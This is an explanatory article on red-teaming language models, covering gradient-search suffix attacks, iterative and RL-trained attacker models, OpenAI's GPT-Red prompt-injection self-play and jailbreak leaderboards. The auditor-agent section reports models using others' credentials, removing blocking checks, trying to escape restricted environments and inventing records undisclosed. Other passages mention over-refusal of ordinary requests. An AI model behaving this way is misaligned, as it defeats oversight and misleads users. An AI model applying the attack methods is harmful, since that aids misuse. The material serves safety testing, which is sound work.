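The rule "Never give the recipe away" is too vague to test, because it's unclear whether listing the ingredients would break it. The testers therefore choose ten details: six quantities, the oven temperature, the baking time, the size of the tin and the order of mixing. An answer scores one point for each correct detail, and five points or more is a violation. The testers set this threshold before seeing any answers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends doing this for tests about hacking. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so the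 testers add some ordinary requests, such as one for a plain sponge recipe.

They send each input ten times because the answers vary.

| Round | Input | Average score out of 10 | Violations in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct request for the recipe | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Request for a story about baking the cake | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Request for a shopping list | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Request for a shopping list for a stated number of cakes | 5 | 6 |
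| 3 | The round 2 request plus a question about the oven | 8 | 10 |
| | *The developer repairs the chatbot* | | |
| 4 | The round 3 input again | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Request for the same facts in the form of a kitchen log | 6 | 8 |

No response in round 1 breaks the rule, but the shopping list scores 3, so the testers develop that idea. A judge that recorded only pass or fail would have given all three inputs a zero, leaving the testers with no indication of what to try next.

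By the end of round 3 there are 16 violations. Grouping them shows that they all happen because the chatbot treats quantities as shopping information, not as part of the recipe. The developer can now repair this by training the model on examples of the fault, rewriting the instructions or adding a filter. In round 4 the old attack fails every time, but the chatbot also refuses four of ten requests for a plain sponge, so the repair has made it less useful. In round 5 a new format gets the chatbot to reveal the quantities again.

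Testers of real systems work in much the same way. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, who asked a chatbot for the ingredients to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such findings to the company that makes the chatbot, which tries to fix the problems and reports back.

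### Human testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes one of the largest early projects with human attackers. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with its models and try to make them behave badly. At each turn, the model offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a failure and produced pairs of replies for training a model that scores harmlessness. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% successful.

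People are good at finding failures that nobody had thought to list. Some workers tried subtle ways to elicit misinformation from the model, and when reviewers sorted a sample of attacks by topic, "Other" was one of the more common labels. Requests for help with lying or cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they are harder to recognise as harmful than requests for insults.

The attacks were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Some workers wrote a template for an insult, then changed one or two words each time so they could finish more paid tasks per hour. No crowdworker asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked on one version, but the published data contained no attacks of this kind.

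Judging whether an attack had succeeded was also difficult. Three reviewers and the original attacker agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether workers understood enough chemistry to tell a working recipe from a useless one.

Companies and governments still use human testers, often with more expertise than crowdworkers. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest, offering $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading models, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

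### One model writing tests for another

A few months before Anthropic published its crowdworker study, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that a language model could write the tests. The target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of the underlying model, given a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, produced 500,000 different ones. The chatbot answered each of them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

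There were too many failures to read one by one, so Perez and colleagues used a program to group them. It averaged the numerical representations of the words in each question, then used these averages to sort the questions into 100 clusters of similar ones. A developer can read a few questions from each cluster and look for a shared cause.

This method is good at finding failures that ordinary users might meet. Only 2.3% of the generated questions were offensive, compared with 36% of those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier project, but some of the inoffensive questions still got an offensive answer. The method's weakness is that a model writes what is common in its training text, so topics it rarely produces go almost untested even in half a million questions. Someone who wants help with a weapon also will not phrase the request like a typical conversation starter.

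### Search guided by gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. They left the harmful request unchanged and added a 20-token suffix, which a program then altered to make compliance more likely. They measured compliance by the probability that the response begins by agreeing to the request and restating it, since a model that starts this way usually goes on to provide the content. Maximising the probability of one particular harmful answer would have been too narrow, because a request has many possible answers.

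If x is the whole input and t(1), …, t(H) are the tokens of the desired opening, the program minimises this loss:

L(x) = −log p(t(1), …, t(H) | x) = −Σ log p(t(i) | x, t(1), …, t(i−1))

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of the opening probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0036 and the loss is 5.6. If changing one token of the suffix raises the first probability to 0.2, the product becomes 0.072 and the loss falls to 2.6. The first token usually matters most, because it is where the model starts to refuse or comply.

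With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are two million ways to change one token of a 20-token suffix, too many to run at every step. The gradient of the loss gives a quick estimate of how much each change would help. The estimate is rough because it assumes a tiny change, whereas swapping a token is a large one, so the program uses it only to draw up a shortlist:

1. For each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 replacement tokens that the gradient ranks highest.
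2. Pick 512 of these 5,120 possible swaps at random and run the model on each.
3. Make the swap that gives the lowest loss, then repeat, for 500 steps in all.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for 25 requests and looks for swaps that lower the total. On Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, one suffix succeeded on all 25 requests and on 98 of 100 others that the program had not used.

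The method needs the target's gradients, which companies do not publish. Zou and colleagues got round this by optimising suffixes on open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then sending them to commercial ones. They tried 388 new requests:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with one suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

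Researchers do not fully understand why attacks transfer between models. Shared training is probably one reason. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would explain why GPT-3.5 was much more vulnerable than Claude 2. Models trained on similar text may also come to rely on the same fragile patterns. Optimising a suffix for longer can reduce transfer. In one run, the suffix's success on other companies' models rose during the first half of the optimisation, then began to fall as the program fitted quirks of the source models, even though the loss on those models did not get worse.

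Gradient search is good at finding inputs that no person would write, but later researchers measured much lower success rates than were first reported. Zou and colleagues reported 56% success on single requests against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Chao and colleagues got 2%. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, got 4.2% by human labels. They also ran eight automated judges on the same responses from this model and a newer one, and the judges' success rates ranged only from 1.9% to 7.7%. The choice of judge therefore cannot explain most of the drop from 56%. Differences in how each team set up the model and ran the attack probably matter more.

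### Attackers that revise after a refusal

Chao and colleagues use an attacker model instead of gradients to find prompts. The attacker receives a goal and general strategies for persuasion, and writes a prompt. The target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, generates a description of what to improve, and tries again. This is black-box testing, so it works on any model that answers queries. The resulting prompts are also readable.

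The tester has to divide a fixed number of queries between breadth and depth. With 90 queries, the tester could start 30 separate conversations and revise up to three times in each, or start three and revise up to 30 times. Chao and colleagues found many short conversations more effective and used the first arrangement. Against Vicuna-13B, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests and needed ten queries on average when it worked. Gradient search used about 256,000 queries, although this was a fixed budget on a copy of the model that the researchers ran themselves. The attack's readable prompts also transferred better from Vicuna to GPT-4, where they worked for 27% of requests, compared with 4% for the gradient method.

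The attack succeeded on 4% of requests with Llama-2 and on none with Claude 2. It used only three rounds of revision, and an attacker is limited to approaches that its training makes likely.

In this method, the judge's verdict both measures the result and ends the search. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 answers. They preferred to undercount successes rather than overcount them, so they chose a judge that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers, although it missed 47% of harmful ones. If the errors were independent, this judge would wrongly flag at least one of 90 harmless answers more than 99% of the time. It must have been far more reliable on plain refusals, because it recorded no successes against Claude 2, but the risk of false successes is why testers should check successes by hand when a search makes many attempts.

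### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker that revises its prompts starts from scratch with each new goal. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker's parameters, making prompts like the successful ones more likely. Perez and colleagues tried this in 2022, using the judge's estimate of offensiveness as the reward. The rate of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible" because training had converged on one kind of question that worked.

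Rewarding an attacker's average score can be expected to push it towards a single pattern of attack. Suppose one pattern works 60% of the time, another 30% and a third 10%. An attacker that uses all three equally succeeds about 33% of the time, while one that uses only the best succeeds 60% of the time. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the attacker's original way of writing. With a stronger penalty, the attacker found fewer failures, but its questions were about as varied and difficult as those of the paid human attackers.

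In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI say that earlier methods could usually produce varied attacks or successful ones, but rarely both. They split the task into two steps. The first generates a wide range of goals, and the second trains an attacker to achieve them. The attacker gets no reward for achieving an easier goal than the one it was assigned.

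Training also makes the judge's errors more harmful, because the attacker learns to produce them. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) includes a polite, if slightly odd, answer to a question about whether a cat is a good friend, which the judge gave a 99% probability of being toxic. An attacker trained with that judge would learn to ask more harmless questions like this one. The same paper reports that none of its human participants got a response rated above 50%, but with such a judge this is weak evidence that programs are better than people at finding real harm. One of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested would have misled a search more seriously. It flagged 34 responses from one model that the human labeller considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons.

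### GPT-Red and self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call it the largest documented safety training run in *GPT-Red*. Most of the training concerned *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the outsider instead of its user.

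The method is *self-play*, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, the defenders, train at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

1. The training software picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could insert text. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees what the defender did, often with the token probabilities, and revises the draft as many times as its budget allows.
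3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider could not reach, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it gains little by refusing everything.
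6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. This partly counters the tendency to repeat one pattern, but in early runs with a single defender, the attacker still often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then used many defenders, each robust to different attacks, so that no one pattern worked on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that had succeeded against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weakness.

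OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post published with the paper, reports a rerun of a 2025 contest in which people tried to inject prompts into AI agents. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Some of this gap comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it first, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine that an AI agent managed in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

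These results are weaker evidence about harmful responses, because success at getting an agent to leak a file doesn't reliably indicate success at getting a chatbot to explain a nerve agent. GPT-Red did train on some conversations in which a user seeks forbidden help, with a reward that depended on how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible. Wallace and colleagues excluded attacks that already contained the forbidden content and merely asked the model to translate it, since an attacker learns nothing new from the answer. But they say that GPT-Red has had less training on requests for forbidden help, on images and on conversations with several turns.

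### Auditor agents

In December 2026 OpenAI described *auditor agents*, which search over situations as well as wording. An auditor can change the task it gives a model and the model's environment. It watches what the model does, then adjusts the next attempt. In the bakery example, an auditor might leave the chatbot's instructions alone but put in its inbox a supplier's form that cannot be completed without the quantities.

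When a model acts on a computer, a failure may depend on circumstances that no user would think to describe in a prompt. OpenAI's auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, or tried to get out of a restricted environment to recover lost data. In another case, a model invented replacement records and did not tell the user. OpenAI gives the auditors a lot of computing power because the failures it wants to find may be too rare to appear in normal use or too serious to wait for.

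OpenAI has not said how often the auditors found such behaviour or how many attempts they made, so the examples show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. An auditor that can change the environment may also create one that no deployed model would be used in. OpenAI says it validates findings before turning them into regular tests.

### Coverage

Testers have no complete list of a model's weaknesses, so they can't tell what share they have found. The number of attempts is a poor guide to that share. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that made 674 attacks on an open-weight Meta model in about three hours. Given a goal in plain language, the agent chose the attacks, ran them and scored the results. The attacks covered 68 goals but used only three types of attack and five ways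 of disguising a request, so they tried few distinct ideas.

Automated attackers tend to favor attacks that already work. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), trained attackers that met resistance on one topic often moved to another where they succeeded more easily. A safety assessment needs nearly the opposite, because developers usually defend the most dangerous topics best, and those topics need the most persistent attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that when an attacker is pushed to be original, many of its new attacks fail. The attacker may also refuse to take part. Dreadnode's agent sometimes declined to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model classified the goal as harmful. OpenAI avoided this in some experiments by using a helpful-only model as the attacker.

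Measures of variety can also mislead. Perez and colleagues compared questions by the sequences of words they shared. By such a measure, two differently worded requests for the bakery's shopping list would look like separate discoveries, even though they exploit the same fault. Grouping failures by cause gives a better count, but it usually takes human judgement and covers only failures that somebody has found.

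Human testers bring in ideas from outside an automated attacker's training, but they are slow and expensive. The two can work together. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI gives GPT-Red attacks that people have invented and has it look for all the variations. People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and most human attackers would have little trouble with the long conversations it handles badly. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told the magazine that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. Nobody has a good method for working that out in advance.

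### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a new model is to replay attacks that worked on earlier ones, but this usually makes the new model look safer than it is. Developers have often seen the attacks and trained on them, and that training may have fixed the model's responses to those particular prompts without removing the underlying weakness, as happened with the bakery's chatbot in round 4. Even if no one trained on them, the attacks were fitted to an older model's faults, whereas a real attacker will keep changing an attack until it gets past the new model's defences.

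A fair test lets the attacker respond to the defence. The attacker should know roughly how the defence works, be able to query it, and have time to revise the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past the published defences tested in this way.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller version of the same gap. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none of them worked. When GPT-Red could practise on the model and write new attacks for the same kind of scenario, its success rate was below 4%. That is low, but a tester who only replayed the old attacks would have reported zero. GPT-5.6 had also been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

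Fixed sets are still useful for checking whether an old fault has come back and for comparing models on identical inputs. OpenAI turns its auditors' findings into fixed tests for these reasons. Adaptive tests are harder to compare because the result depends on the attacker's effort. Chao and colleagues stopped after 90 queries per request, and Zou and colleagues after about 256,000 evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. Readers cannot tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong defence or a short search unless the report also gives the number of queries, the time and the access that the attackers had.

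## How well released models withstand attack

How well a released model withstands attack depends heavily on who is attacking. In July 2026, attacks built mostly from public techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of four leading models and none on the other two. But government testers with more access had already found universal jailbreaks for one of the latter two.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

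FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks on models from four companies and described the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 67 techniques, adapting most from papers, code repositories and online forums and developing a few themselves. Some techniques carry the harmful request, some add a persona or a false claim of authority, some change the request's format, and a few are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

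The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To avoid running every combination on every request, the researchers tested in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Those that passed both stages were tested on all 72. A combination that worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

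| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Total | Cost per universal jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The random combinations did well mostly in domains where the expert's also did well, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

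Protection also varied by domain within a model. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better protected than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

These results cover only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack after seeing the target's response, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. They also did not check whether the answers were correct. All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

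### How long experts need

Testers can also measure resistance by timing how long experts take to break a system. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbreaks extracted forbidden information that was roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

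The effort needed to break some systems had risen a great deal. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. These are single measurements, and another expert might have been faster or slower. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes his team's work at the institute and calls expert time a "pretty rough metric".

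Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Companies have focused on a few dangers. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

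### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a trial in which people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight levels in February 2025. Four participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report that over 1,700 hours of attacks on the successor system produced no universal jailbreak.

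In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an automated search that found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers. The search used 660,000 queries and cost about $330. On questions that the search had not used, the jailbreak raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and simple changes to the prompts raised it to 68%. The long human trials were good evidence of how well the filters withstood the methods people used in them, but not of how well they would withstand a new kind of search. The $330 excludes the researchers' time, and a developer that watches for suspicious accounts might notice hundreds of thousands of queries.

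### GPT-5.6 Sol: no jailbreaks in one test, several in another

Test results for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2026, appear to conflict partly because the tests took place at different times. Private testing organisations got access on 3 June. OpenAI announced a limited release in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with the general release on 9 July. According to the July card, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack help in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July and found none.

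In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published on 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They do not say who found it or when, so it may be one of the institute's. If someone found it after launch, it would be stronger evidence that the released system is vulnerable, because OpenAI would already have made its pre-launch repairs. Gleave runs FAR.AI and evidently did not think the jailbreak contradicted FAR.AI's null result.

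The two teams also did very different things:

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Before launch, between rounds of repairs | After launch |
| Attacks | New ones, developed over several rounds | 1,500 fixed combinations |
| Access | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the filters' verdicts as they happened | Ordinary paid access |
| What counted | Jailbreaks for cyber misuse, including long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws | Written answers to at least 75% of a domain's requests |

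The institute's access makes its result a poor estimate of what an outsider could do in the same time, because an attacker who can see which filter blocked a prompt, and why, knows what to change. But the result shows that the weaknesses existed, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's result shows that someone who recombines public techniques is unlikely to find a universal jailbreak quickly. This matters because most would-be attackers lack the institute's skills.

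As with GPT-5.6, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, though the institute had found one for cyber requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Claude Fable 5 had been jailbroken before FAR.AI tested it. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted the model on 12 June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July after addressing the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe that jailbreak as narrow, so it may not have met FAR.AI's definition of universal.

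### Single prompts and whole conversations

Cisco compared 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in May 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* puts the scale at roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could rephrase a request, build up context or escalate gradually. Cisco gives these attack success rates:

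| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

GPT-5.4 looks about as safe as the Claude models on single prompts, but it failed distinctly more often over several turns. The highest multi-turn failure rate was 88.30%, for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) therefore treats safety as dependent on the type of test, the attacker's strategy and the model's settings.

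Longer attacks did not always work better. Amazon's three Nova models failed less often over several turns than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all the models, at 7.89%. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of turns is not the only difference between them, and no standard factor converts one rate to the other.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that multi-turn tests commonly use prepared dialogues of only three to ten turns. It found that, in much longer conversations, a model's safety on the first turn did not reliably predict its later behaviour.

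Anthropic made a related criticism in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard summarises. Tests that score replies separately can miss a harmful purpose that emerges over several questions. For example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a widowed relative, and the questions gradually turn out to be preparation for a romance scam, though each one may look harmless. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and react to each answer, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

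The paper also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on this measure but could leave a person in danger without help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers newer models but mostly different failures. The results iAfrica reports are for prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but iAfrica gives no figures.

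### Why success rates from different studies do not compare

The number of attempts can change a rate more than anything about the model. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
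| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

One study could therefore report 1% and another 63% for the same model and attack. The same formula can convert Gray Swan's figures to rates per attack. If all 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack, and Gemini's 2.3% to about 0.15%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose an attack always works on one request in 100 and never on the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, and repeating it 100 times on each request does not raise that rate. An attacker who learns from failures, however, may do better than the formula predicts. Readers cannot tell from a single average which of these situations applies.

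The choice of requests matters just as much. Davies's two times, five hours and ten minutes, were for different requests to the same model. Cisco's single-prompt attacks succeeded most often with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, whereas FAR.AI asked only about weapons and cyberattacks. A company that has spent most of its effort on blocking biology requests could do well in FAR.AI's trial and badly in Cisco's.

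Judge error distorts low and high rates in opposite directions. FAR.AI's researchers labelled 600 answers by hand and found that their automated judge agreed with people 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. If these error rates applied everywhere, the measured rate would be:

measured rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

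A true rate of 0.5% would be measured as 2.7%, and a true rate of 60% as 47%. At the low end, most of the recorded successes would be the judge's mistakes. Cisco's lowest single-prompt rate, 2.19%, is about what a judge with this false-positive rate would report for a model that never failed. Cisco's figure could still be right, because its judge may be better, and FAR.AI's judge produced no false positives in 100 answers from Claude Opus 4.7. But small differences between robust models mean little unless the judge's error rate is known.

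The missed jailbreaks also affect FAR.AI's counts. For biology, the judge missed a third of the harmful answers. If it missed that share for every attack, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge cannot always miss that many, since ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Anthropic's paper describes another error, in which a judge rates a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning.

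Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast roughly in half, by more than 40 percentage points. Help Net Security reports that Cisco found no mention of this kind of difference in public benchmarks or model documentation. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, settings that usually make a model harder to jailbreak.

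Finally, some studies test the model alone and others test it with its filters. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, shows how large the difference can be. OpenAI took the best jailbreak it found and measured how many tasks GPT-5.6 Sol then completed in CyberGym, a set of hacking problems:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
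|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on after repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so it would have been very useful to an attacker if it had not been blocked. The 0% applies only to this attack, which OpenAI's engineers had studied before making the repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's separate jailbreak benchmark, but that benchmark runs without the full set of production safeguards, so it would not reflect any improvement in the filters.

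### Reporting cost instead of a rate

FAR.AI proposes comparing models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that every leading model can be broken at some price, and that the public should know whether that price is high enough. A price accounts for how many attempts the attacker makes, which a success rate often leaves out. It is also more directly relevant to the people a developer wants to stop, because their money and time are limited.

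The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For cyber requests alone, the average was $24. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it works, so Timm and colleagues also calculated the expected cost of finding and confirming the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before success × attempts per combination

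In this calculation, the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Combinations that pass get a longer test, with 103 attempts in all. The estimate also counts near-identical jailbreaks as less than fully separate discoveries, because ten variations on one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. By this method, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 depending on the domain, excluding biology, where nothing worked. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581.

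These prices depend on how sensibly the attacker works. If the attacker skips the quick first test, the price of a cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $581 to about $6,200. When Timm and colleagues varied this and other assumptions, the prices changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate a price for one. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. FAR.AI took the highest success rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding nothing, and calculated what a search would cost at that rate. If it had tried twice as many combinations without success, the figure would have roughly doubled for the same models, so the figure mainly reflects how long FAR.AI looked. Grok 4.5 has the same $14,200 figure for biology. The bound applies only to someone searching the same collection of techniques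 in the same way, and a new method could be much cheaper.

The prices leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's tools and the risk that a company will ban the attacker's account. Expert hours include more of the human work, but they depend on who the expert is and how much access the developer gives. A useful report would give both measures and the number of people who tried.

### From expert hours to an estimate of misuse

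To translate a figure like seven hours into a level of risk, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. The basic calculation estimates how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them would get past the safeguards, and how much the model's help would increase the chance of an attack.

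The following figures are invented. An expert can break one system in ten minutes and the other in seven hours, and a novice is assumed to need ten times as long.

| | Ten-minute system | Seven-hour system |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 200 | 200 |
| Time a novice needs | 100 minutes | 70 hours |
| Share who persist and avoid a ban | 80% | 5% |
| People who get help | 160 | 10 |
| Added chance that each carries out an attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
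| Expected extra attacks per year | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The better safeguards reduce the expected number of extra attacks from about one every six years to one every hundred. Risk falls only 16-fold even though the effort required rises 42-fold. The result depends mostly on how many people give up as the work gets harder, which red-teaming does not measure. The number of people who try and the added chance of an attack are also hard to estimate, because serious attacks are rare.

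The calculation also assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If somebody posts one online, nobody else has to spend the seven hours. If this happened to the better system and made it as easy to misuse as the ten-minute one for the month the developer took to fix it, the expected number of attacks for the year would rise from 0.01 to about 0.02. The speed of repairs can therefore matter as much as the original strength of the safeguards.

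Developers can fix a jailbreak only if they know about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the reporting system is poor. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for reporting jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must sign agreements that restrict what they can publish, so some known jailbreaks may never become public. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

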